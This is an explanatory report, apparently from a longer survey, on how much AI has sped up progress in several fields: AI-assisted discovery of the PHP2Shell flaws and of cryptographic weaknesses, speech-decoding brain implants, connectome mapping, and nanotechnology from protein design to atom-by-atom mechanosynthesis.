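About 70 percent of the world's websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on almost any server using the language. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, calls the flaws one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date.

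| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Researchers find several PHP bugs but believe that nobody can exploit them |
| August 2026 | The security firm Calif finds the first critical flaw with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Weeks later | Google's Wiz team finds both flaws independently, also using AI |
| 17 October | First attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October | PHP's maintainers release the fixes |
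| 22 October | The internet company Cloudflare has counted millions of attempts |

The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the developers had left the 2024 bugs alone because they seemed harmless. Calif's team then produced working exploits, code that uses a flaw to break in. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the bug had stumped people for two years, but the AI-assisted work took two weeks.

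The speed-up from AI depends on how long a good team without it would have needed to write the exploit once it decided to try. If that is six months, AI's two weeks made this step about 13 times faster. Measuring against the full two years would give a speed-up of about 52, but nobody spent those years working on the bug. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes roughly two months of coordinated work on the repair. With those two months added to both cases, the time from starting on the exploit to releasing a fix would fall from eight months to two and a half, a speed-up of 3.2. The six months are only a guess, but they show why AI can speed up this kind of work so much more than it can speed up a frigate programme.

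The model's share of the credit is less clear. OpenAI, which paid for Calif's audit, presents the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Calif used only models that anyone could buy and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. But Wiz found the same flaws within weeks of Calif, after everyone else had missed or dismissed them for years. This timing suggests that the new models made a real difference.

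### From a flaw to a weapon

Finding a flaw is only the first step towards using it. An attacker also needs an exploit that works reliably on servers in real use, and a way past their other defences. A government that wants a cyber weapon also needs a target worth attacking, knowledge of its systems, and some confidence that nobody will fix the flaw before the attack.

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws in the ten hours before they were announced, hundreds of thousands within two hours of the announcement and millions by the next day. Yet Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency, said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than his agency had expected. One security researcher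 said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, so the difficulty was probably enough to stop most attackers but not the best ones.

Some attackers may have known about the flaws before they were patched. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to four days before the fixes. Whittaker thinks these attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. By late October, exploitation was confirmed but not yet widespread, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

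In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It's hard to tell, because a successful warning looks much like a false alarm. The largest web hosts had received protection before the announcement, and many organisations had taken their sites offline. Whittaker credits this coordination with preventing a wave of break-ins. But AI had sped up the discovery of the flaw far more than the repairs, and Whittaker adds that many servers still lack the fix and will take a long time to update.

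### Weaknesses in cryptography

A potentially more serious development came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in a particular program, and have always existed. They do not name the affected algorithms.

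The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Those standards are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems to these standards several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

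The US government had already warned about the discoveries on 2 December, in two notices that differ in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares them. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be right, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them years later. A weakness that nobody can use yet may therefore still endanger information that must stay secret for decades.

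A mathematical weakness often falls far short of a usable attack. The best published attack on the full version of AES-128, a widely used cipher, dates from 2011 and is about four times faster than trying every key. It still needs about 2¹²⁶ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need nearly three trillion years to finish. The weaknesses announced in December are presumably much more serious, because the government asked organisations to hurry.

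As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, two companies reached similar results within a short time of each other. Cryptographers had spent decades looking for weaknesses in the methods that protect the internet, so AI probably brought these discoveries forward by years. But outsiders cannot estimate the task speed-up, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

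The end-to-end time is easier to judge for defenders. The new standards already exist, but replacing the old methods means finding every server, payment terminal and embedded device that uses them. Two of the world's best-equipped software companies, which knew about the problem early, still expect the work to take until 2027.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Official conclusions about these weapons mostly concern risk and include few measurements of pace. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which experts wrote for governments, noted that several developers had added safeguards to their models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The US National Academies found in 2025 that physical production was still a bottleneck for biological threats, though AI has improved a great deal since then. Pruet and colleagues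 list how much AI lowers the resources needed for chemical and biological threats as one of the main open questions. For nuclear weapons, the public record mainly shows delays to the submarines and missiles that carry them.

### How much secrecy hides

Public evidence is a poor guide to secret work. GAO's totals exclude classified programmes, which make up a substantial part of military spending, and some of the programmes it does cover have classified delivery dates. The US Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 but did not acknowledge it until 1988. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency kept this secret until 1997.

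How much the silence tells us depends on how likely we would be to hear about a success. Let q be the probability that the public would know by now if AI had greatly sped up the development of some weapon. Someone who starts out thinking this is as likely as not, and then hears nothing, should lower the probability from 50 percent to

(1 − q) / (2 − q)

If q is 0.9, the result is about 9 percent and the silence is strong evidence against a speed-up, but if q is 0.1, the result is about 47 percent and the silence provides almost no evidence.

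The value of q is high for the delivery of an aircraft carrier or a new submarine, because Congress follows the schedule and the ship is hard to hide. It is lower for Ukrainian drone makers, who like to advertise their products but not their methods. It is probably very low for classified weapons and government hacking tools. A secret software flaw loses most of its value to a government once opponents hear about it and fix their systems.

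Secrecy can also make AI look more useful than it is. Governments want to impress their rivals and arms companies want contracts, so both have reasons to announce large gains that outsiders can't check. The disclosures about PHP and cryptography are more credible than most such claims because other people had to act on them. Website owners needed the PHP fixes, and organisations everywhere have to replace their encryption. A laboratory that used AI to finish a warhead two years early would have no similar reason to disclose it.

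## Speech-decoding brain implants and brain mapping

Research on brain implants is far more open than research on weapons. University teams publish how fast and how accurately each volunteer communicates, so outsiders can follow progress almost year by year. In 2021, an implant decoded about 15 words a minute from a list of 50 and got a quarter of them wrong. By 2026, a man in California had used an implant at home for thousands of hours, talking at 56 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Much of this improvement came from better AI. But nobody can buy a speech implant yet, and most of the remaining work is in surgery, durable hardware and clinical trials.

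### From electrodes to words

Strokes and diseases such as ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) can leave people unable to speak even though they know what they want to say. When they try to speak, the part of the brain that controls the mouth and tongue is still active. A speech implant, one kind of brain–computer interface (BCI), records this activity and turns it into words.

The longest test so far is the one that Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. In 2023, surgeons at the University of California, Davis, placed four small grids of electrodes in the brain of a 45-year-old man with ALS, whom the researchers call T15. His system works in four steps:

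1. The 256 electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and a computer samples it 30,000 times a second.
2. For each electrode, software counts the sharp voltage spikes and measures the strength of the signal. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds, or phonemes, of American English. It updates them every 80 milliseconds.
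4. Language models look for the most likely sequence of words.

The last step combines two kinds of evidence. In a typical system, each candidate sentence W gets a score of roughly

score(W) = log P(signals | W) + α log P(W)

The first term measures how well the sounds of the sentence fit the brain signals. The second measures how likely people are to say that sentence, and α sets the second term's weight. If the network can't tell a "b" from a "p", for example, the language model will score "run me a bath" above "run me a path".

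Speech decoders rely heavily on a language model for their accuracy. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) tested a decoder without one, and it got 23.8 percent of characters wrong. If those errors fell at random, they would spoil about three quarters of all five-letter words. But a strong language model can produce a fluent sentence the person never meant. One sentence that T15 marked as incorrect contained the phrase "premium waters for the anna doll".

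### Results from 2021 to 2026

Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the person was trying to say. If someone tries to say ten words and the system gets one wrong and adds another, the WER is 20 percent.

| Year and team | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate | Participants |
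|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, UC San Francisco | 50 | 15 | 26% | 1 |
| 2023, Stanford | 50 | 62 | 9.1% | 1 |
| 2023, Stanford | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | 1 |
| 2023, UC San Francisco | 1,024 | 78 | 25% | 1 |
| 2024, UC Davis | 125,000 | about 30 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 2025, Stanford and others (inner speech) | 50 | – | 14–33% | 3 |
| 2025, Stanford and others (inner speech) | 125,000 | – | 26–54% | 2 |
| 2026, UC Davis (speaking aloud) | 125,000 | 31 | 0.8% | 1 |
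| 2026, UC Davis (mouthing silently) | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% | 1 |

Before these trials, people with implants usually typed by steering a cursor, at about 8 words a minute. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes a participant who reached 18 words a minute by imagining writing letters by hand. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, from Stanford, then reported decoding speech at 62 words a minute, 3.4 times the previous record. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

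*A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023), published in the same issue of *Nature* as the Stanford paper, describes a UC San Francisco system that gave a paralysed woman a voice and an animated face as well as text. Speed has not risen much since then. Most of the progress has been in accuracy, beginning with *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, in which the UC Davis team's system got 97.5 percent of words right.

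These scores come from tests in which participants repeat sentences from a screen. T15's results in everyday use are weaker but more informative. Over 19 months he used the system for more than 3,800 hours, wrote about 183,000 sentences with it and kept a full-time job. He marked 53 percent of the sentences entirely correct, corrected another 13 percent and called 26 percent mostly correct. His earlier methods, a head-controlled mouse and an expert interpreter, were each slower than 7 words a minute.

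Text lacks tone of voice, and listeners have to wait for it, so some teams decode brain signals into sound. In 2025 the San Francisco group and colleagues at Berkeley streamed a synthetic voice about a second after the participant began trying to speak. The system produced 47.5 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary and 90.9 with a set of 50 phrases, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). The UC Davis group removed nearly all of the delay in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), and the participant could change his intonation and sing short melodies. But listeners who transcribed his speech understood him only about 56 percent of the time, Notebookcheck (2025) reported. A system that produces each sound immediately can't use later words to correct earlier ones.

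Trying to speak is tiring for someone with paralysis, so researchers have also tested inner speech, in which people only imagine the words. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa et al., 2025) reports that inner speech produces a weaker version of the brain activity seen in attempted speech. Three participants used it to produce sentences in real time, with far more errors than current systems make with attempted speech. The researchers also detected numbers when two participants silently counted shapes without being told to use words. To protect privacy, the researchers trained one decoder to ignore inner speech and made another that stays locked until the user imagines a password.

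All the results in the table come from five people. One of them, T15, took part in three of the studies, and the word error rate for inner speech was more than twice as high in one participant as in another. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, compare results only within the conditions of each test and do not pool them, because the tasks and participants differ so much. With so few volunteers and such varied results, we don't know how well these systems would work for a typical patient.

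### Better decoders or better electrodes

*From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent progress to better long-term recordings, better neural networks, and users who adapt to the decoder. These causes can be separated in some cases.

The cleanest evidence comes from testing different decoders on the same recordings. The person and the electrodes don't change, so any improvement must come from the software. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) describes a dataset of 10,850 sentences that Stanford's participant attempted, which other researchers can use to test their decoders. Zhang (2026), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, reduced the word error rate for one class of decoder by nearly three fifths, from 24.7 to 10.2 percent.

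T15's results support the same conclusion. He has had the same electrodes since 2023, but his error rate on prompted sentences fell from 2.5 to 0.8 percent after the team switched to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The comparison isn't perfect, since only the last three test sessions used the new network, and it had much more of T15's speech to learn from. His speed also rose, from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute, but that was because he stopped trying to make sounds and began mouthing the words silently.

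Electrodes mattered more between 2021 and 2024. The first San Francisco system recorded from the surface of the brain, while Stanford's used electrodes that penetrate it and can pick up individual neurons. The Stanford team said these more detailed recordings made its result possible. T15 had 256 electrodes in the speech area, compared with the 128 that provided Stanford's data. But he and Stanford's participant were different people with different decoders, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the fall from 23.8 to 2.5 percent.

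*Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reviews 15 studies of implants that penetrate the brain, all of which used electrodes from one company, Blackrock Neurotech. Surgeons first implanted this type of electrode in a paralysed person in 2004. Machine learning has therefore produced much better results from an old device, and it probably accounts for most of the gain in accuracy since 2024.

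### From a trial to a product

T15's system is far from ready for hospitals to prescribe. Wires run through his skin to a rack of four computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes to set it up each day. But more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each grid still picked up neurons after 19 months.

One of the largest improvements in his daily life came when the terms of the trial changed to let his carers connect the system themselves. For the first nine months, a research assistant had to be present whenever he used it, and he averaged 3.7 hours a day. After the change, the average rose to 9.5 hours.

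Companies are trying to turn such systems into products. In the United States, they normally run a small feasibility study and then a larger "pivotal" trial, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide whether to allow sales. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander describes the leading companies as moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials.

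| Company | Position of the electrodes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | In the brain, on flexible threads | Has FDA permission for a pivotal trial |
| Synchron | Inside a blood vessel | Has paused enrolment in its trial |
| Paradromics | In the brain | Is running a feasibility study |
| Neuracle (China) | On the membrane around the brain | Has approval in China, for hand movement |

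Neuralink is the furthest along of the American companies. It announced on 25 November that the FDA had allowed LINK, its pivotal trial on controlling digital devices, after more than 30 people had received its implant. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people will take part or when the trial might end. Neuralink also has a speech trial, VOICE, but had not published peer-reviewed data from it when Myle described it in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*.

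Doctors thread Synchron's implant through the jugular vein, which avoids open brain surgery. In June the company was preparing a pivotal trial for 2026, after raising $200 million, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). On 12 November it paused enrollment in a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes to the electronics in the body. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that the company had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not asked for the pause. Synchron works with Nvidia's computing platform and OpenAI's models, but these cannot fix the lead.

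Paradromics' first long-term participant shows how quickly decoding can now progress. She received a fully implanted, wireless device in June 2026. The company says that by September she was choosing her own words and had talked to her grandchildren by phone. Paradromics was founded in 2015, so it took about 11 years to reach the operation and another three months to reach conversation. A perfect decoder on the day after surgery would have shortened the whole period by about 2 percent. Paradromics also reports four years of stable recordings from two sheep, which no software could have produced sooner.

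China's medical regulator approved Neuracle's NEO implant in March 2026, less than three years after the first patient received one. NEO, the first brain-decoding implant on the market, has only eight electrodes and helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects using a powered glove. It needs little decoding, and its simple, less invasive hardware was easier to test and approve than a device that can produce whole sentences. In 2025 a team in Shanghai decoded Mandarin speech from one volunteer at about 50 characters a minute, with roughly a quarter of the characters wrong.

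AI could still save time setting up each implant. Speech decoders need a lot of data from every new patient, and Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026) are looking for ways to reuse data from earlier patients in *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*. But a trial that follows patients for a year will still take at least a year, whether it tests an implant or a new drug.

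### Wiring diagrams of the brain

Brain mapping depends on AI at least as much. A connectome, or wiring diagram of a brain, shows every neuron and the synapses that pass signals between them. Researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional stack. A person or a program then has to trace each neuron through thousands of slices.

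People originally traced neurons by eye. In 1986, after more than a decade of work, John White and colleagues published the first nearly complete diagram of a nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons. Neural networks now do most of the tracing. They learn from examples that people have marked, then predict which pixels belong to the same cell. They sometimes split one neuron in two or merge two into one, and human proofreaders have to find and fix these errors.

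Small improvements in the software matter a great deal because neurons are so long and thin. If errors occur at random, once every ℓ millimetres on average, the chance of tracing a branch of length L without any error is

P = e^(−L/ℓ)

If tracing a neuron produces an average of one error per millimetre, the chance of tracing a 10-millimetre branch without any errors is about 1 in 22,000. At an average of one error per 10 millimetres, the chance rises to 37 percent, and proofreaders have an average of one correction to make instead of ten.

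Maps of the fruit fly brain give a rough measure of the labour saved. A map of about 25,000 neurons in part of the brain, published in 2020, took around 50 person-years of proofreading. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues needed about 33 person-years for all 139,255 neurons of an adult fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), or about an eighth as much work per neuron. The two teams used different images and standards, and many of the added neurons are small, so the gain from better software alone may be smaller. But both maps relied on automatic tracing, and the speed-up over tracing by hand would be far larger.

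In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), the MICrONS consortium, which started the project in 2016, mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, about the size of a grain of sand. The sample contains roughly 200,000 cells, 523 million synapses and 4 kilometres of axons, the fibres that carry signals away from neurons. Software traced all of it, but people had thoroughly checked only a small share of the neurons when the results were published. Later in 2025, another group released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons.

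A whole mouse brain has about 500 times the volume of the MICrONS sample and some 70 million neurons. If proofreading took as long per neuron as it did for the fly, a mouse brain would take about 17,000 person-years, or $1.7 billion at $100,000 a year. If it took as long per metre of wiring, the cost would be about $44 billion, because mouse neurons have much more wiring each than those of the fly, whose whole brain has only 150 metres. Both estimates are crude, but a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, also put the cost of a mouse connectome in the billions.

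The non-profit E11 Bio hopes to bring this down to about $100 million. Its researchers give neurons random combinations of proteins that work like barcodes, so software can recognise the same cell on both sides of a gap. In 2025 they reported that this method, which changes the tissue as well as the software, made automatic tracing about eight times as accurate.

Even if tracing were free, mapping a brain would still take time because the tissue has to be photographed first. The MICrONS team spent about half a year photographing its cubic millimetre with several microscopes. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take 250 years. A laboratory could finish in five years by buying 50 times as many microscopes, but AI would not have made each microscope any faster.

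### AI as a part of the technology

AI's contribution is easier to see here than in chip design or fusion because it is part of the finished system. T15's implant produces only voltages, which a neural network decodes into speech. Nobody could trace the images of the fly's brain in a lifetime without automatic tracing. Without AI, paralysed people would probably still be typing with cursors at a few words a minute. This is strong evidence that AI has improved speech implants and made large brain maps possible.

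T15's speech decoding is weaker evidence that AI speeds up neurotechnology research in general, because the networks involved do one specialised job and don't design electrodes, recruit patients or repair leads. Connectomes are stronger evidence, because a map is itself a scientific result and AI removed most of the labour of making it. For implants, a shorter time from the first human operation to approval would suggest faster research. Too few devices have been approved to tell whether that time is falling, and the only approved device in the table has eight electrodes.

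## Nanotechnology and building with atomic precision

Nanotechnology has no measure of progress comparable to the words per minute and error rates used for speech implants, partly because people use the word "nanotechnology" for three very different things.

Nanomaterials are already on sale. They contain particles, films or tubes roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, such as zinc oxide in sunscreen, quantum dots in televisions and the balls of fat that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Chemists make them in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes.

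Self-assembling structures come closer to atomic precision. A designer chooses the sequence of a protein or a set of DNA strands, and the molecules fold or join into the planned shape in water. Nearly every copy has the same structure, but the designer has to work with the chemistry of living cells.

The American engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, used it for a more ambitious idea he called molecular manufacturing. Machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and join them a few atoms at a time to build a huge range of products. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which promotes the idea, imagines a system that might fit on a desk and turn natural gas or propane into diamond-like objects, but nobody has built one.

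AI has done a lot for protein design and something for nanoparticles, but so far very little for Drexler's proposal.

### Nanoparticles made by robots

A nanoparticle's properties depend on its size and shape, which depend on temperature, concentrations and mixing speed. Self-driving laboratories can search through these settings much as they do for battery materials. Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle (2025), in *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis*, describe a German system, MINERVA, that makes, purifies and measures seven materials, including metal and silica particles. Anker, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns*, start from the scattering pattern they want and have an autonomous laboratory look for a recipe for particles that produce it.

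The review *Autonomous Nanomedicine* describes one robot that prepares up to 96 formulations of fat particles in a working day and a newer device, LIBRIS, that produces 1,000 to 1,200 an hour. But LIBRIS's speed comes from eight tiny mixers working in parallel, not from AI. Another review, *Cancer Drug Delivery with Nanoparticles and Biomolecules*, describes NanoMAP, a proposed AI-guided laboratory for nanomedicines, as a conceptual roadmap with no performance figures.

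Few studies have measured how AI compares with people at this work. In *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (2017), Vasilios Duros and colleagues had chemists and an algorithm look for conditions in which a giant metal-oxide molecule would crystallise. The algorithm covered about six times as much of the range of conditions as the chemists did. Its predictions of whether crystals would form were then correct 82 percent of the time, against 77 percent for the chemists. Covering more conditions doesn't mean finding a useful particle six times sooner, and these were single large molecules, so the result may not apply to ordinary nanoparticles.

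### Proteins designed by AI

Within nanotechnology, AI has made the clearest difference in protein design, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machines.

Much of the work concerns binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a virus. Designing one usually takes four steps:

1. A generative model proposes a backbone, the path of the protein chain through space. It starts from random positions and removes the noise little by little until a plausible chain lies against the target.
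2. A second network chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone. The benchmark *ProtDBench* (2026) uses eight sequences for each backbone.
3. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts how each sequence will fold, and the designers discard those that don't match the plan.
4. Microbes or cell extracts make the remaining proteins, and researchers measure whether they bind.

Newer models combine the first two steps. Complexa, described in *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026), can propose the structure and the sequence together. Earlier models often produced the same binder repeatedly, so Complexa's developers count only unique successes.

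In these two benchmarks, a design counts as a "success" if it passes a computer check, but such checks are not very reliable. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,766 designed binders tested in laboratories. Many designs with high scores from structure predictors did not bind, and adding a physics-based score helped identify those that did.

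Laboratory results in protein design have improved greatly. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Joseph Watson and colleagues reported that 19 percent of the binders they tested worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of their group's older, physics-based method. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported rates from 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target. ByteDance's *SeedProteo* (2025) reached 70 to 80 percent on two targets of medical interest, and some of its designs bound extremely tightly. Each team chose its own targets and its own definition of binding, so the later figures don't form a clean trend, but those differences can't explain a jump as large as the one in 2023.

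The practical gain from a higher hit rate shrinks quickly. If each design works with probability h, independently of the others, the number of designs needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

With a hit rate h of 0.2 percent, a laboratory has to test about 1,500 designs. At 19 percent it needs 15, and at 75 percent it needs 3. Laboratories commonly test 96 samples on one plate, so most of the time saving for an average target had been achieved by 2023. Better models still matter for difficult targets, where the hit rate may be close to zero.

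Testing also improves the designs. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target. For the protein myoglobin, 20 of 196 designs worked in the first round. The rate fell to 9 of 244 in the second, when the researchers excluded strands that stuck to things other than the protein, and rose to 184 of 549 in the third. This approach beat a dozen measures from existing prediction software that had not been given any of the results. AI shortened the search, but the agents still needed the laboratory rounds, which are the slow part.

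Enzymes are harder to design because they have to speed up a reaction as well as bind a molecule. In *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* (2023), Andy Yeh and colleagues tested 7,648 designs for a light-producing enzyme and found three that worked. They then used what they had learned to design enzymes for a related molecule, and 2 of 46 worked, about a hundred times the earlier rate. Anna Lauko and colleagues reported in *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025) that their designed enzymes were about as efficient as a typical natural one, though they measured this on a test molecule that splits easily.

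Moving parts are further behind. In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues designed proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring. The ring could sit at several angles, but nothing drove its rotation. A year later, Florian Praetorius and colleagues made protein hinges that change shape when another molecule binds to them. The most convincing motor of that period was made of DNA rather than protein. Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich built it by DNA origami, in which hundreds of short strands fold a long one into shape, and turned it with an alternating electric field. These are single demonstrations, so they don't provide a series of success rates like the one for binders.

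Faster design has had less effect on products. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid vaccine built on a protein particle that University of Washington researchers had designed with older software and published in 2016. Even if AI had designed the particle in a day, the vaccine would still have needed manufacturing and trials. If finding a binder takes six months of a ten-year drug project, cutting that to one month with AI speeds up the whole project by only about 4%.

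### Moving single atoms

Proteins assemble themselves, but with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) an operator can place individual atoms. The microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a small voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls about tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre the gap widens, so a computer can map the surface by recording the current or the height of the tip. To move an atom, the operator lowers the tip until it attracts the atom, drags the atom sideways and raises the tip. Most such experiments take place in a vacuum at a few degrees above absolute zero, so that the atoms stay in place.

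IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. Automation of this kind of work came long before modern AI. Stroscio, Celotta and colleagues (2014) used path-planning software to assemble structures without a person placing each atom. *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory* (2016) reports storing 1,016 bytes by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms.

Machine learning has mostly made this automation less fragile. In *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning*, Chen, Aapro and colleagues (2022) trained a network to move silver atoms by choosing the voltage, the conductance, and where the tip should start and stop. After about 6,000 practice moves, the network succeeded in all 100 test tasks. Hand-tuned settings did equally well with one tip, but succeeded only 92 and 68 percent of the time after the tip changed shape. With more training, the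 network recovered to above 95 percent.

The network then built a pattern of 42 silver atoms in about an hour, using 66 moves of roughly a minute each. Scanning the surface to check the result took most of each minute, so choosing better moves can't shorten that minute much. At the same pace, the practice moves would have taken about 100 hours.

The tip is the other difficulty. Its last few atoms determine how well it works, and nobody can see them directly. Operators recondition a bad tip by pulsing the voltage or pressing the tip gently into the surface, then scan again to see whether it got better or worse. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules, but a person still had to step in to recondition the tip.

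Language models can now repair the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope in favourable cases. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught AI agents the procedure, damaged a tip on purpose and left an agent to repair it without help. The agent had the tip working again in 70.8 minutes. Another agent, based on Claude Opus 5, took 116 minutes to repair a second tip while the microscope had a jammed motor, which the researchers had told it about. It applied the same voltage pulse twice. The first pulse made the tip worse, and the second sharpened it.

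The agents did worse when the researchers hid the problem. One never worked out that its tip was bent, though a human operator also failed to get a good image with that tip. Another searched for 222 minutes without finding a clean patch of surface. A person then turned the sample holder by hand, which the agent could not do, and the agent finished in 29 minutes. The agents certainly save human attention, but it is less clear whether they are faster. Cheng and colleagues say that conditioning can take an expert hours, although they did not time experts on the same tips.

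### Drexler, Smalley and the carbon experiments

Dragging atoms across a surface falls far short of building solid objects, which requires making strong chemical bonds at chosen points. Drexler and Richard Smalley argued about whether this was possible. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped carbon molecule.

In exchanges between 2001 and 2003, Smalley raised two main objections. A reaction involves many atoms at once, and there isn't room for enough "fingers" to control them all. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one might not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. A tool would hold one reactive group in the right position, and the geometry would favour the intended reaction. He also pointed to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins from genetic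 instructions. Smalley answered that such machinery needs water and so can't make materials like steel or silicon crystals.

Experiments by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, now bear on this dispute. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reverses the usual arrangement. The moving probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, and tall molecules standing on the surface below serve as both imaging tips and chemical tools. Chemists know the structure of these molecules, so the method avoids the problem of not knowing the tip's structure. In the first tests, a tool removed a chosen hydrogen atom from the silicon in 27 of 28 attempts.

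To add carbon, the operators first create a reactive site by removing two hydrogen atoms. They strip a protective iodine atom from a tool, line the tool up with the site, turn off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. The tool bonds to the silicon. As it pulls away, a bond inside the tool usually breaks before the new bond to the silicon does, leaving a pair of carbon atoms behind, although calculations give the two bonds nearly equal strength. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing nine pairs in the shape of an X and extending some pairs into chains of four atoms.

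| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

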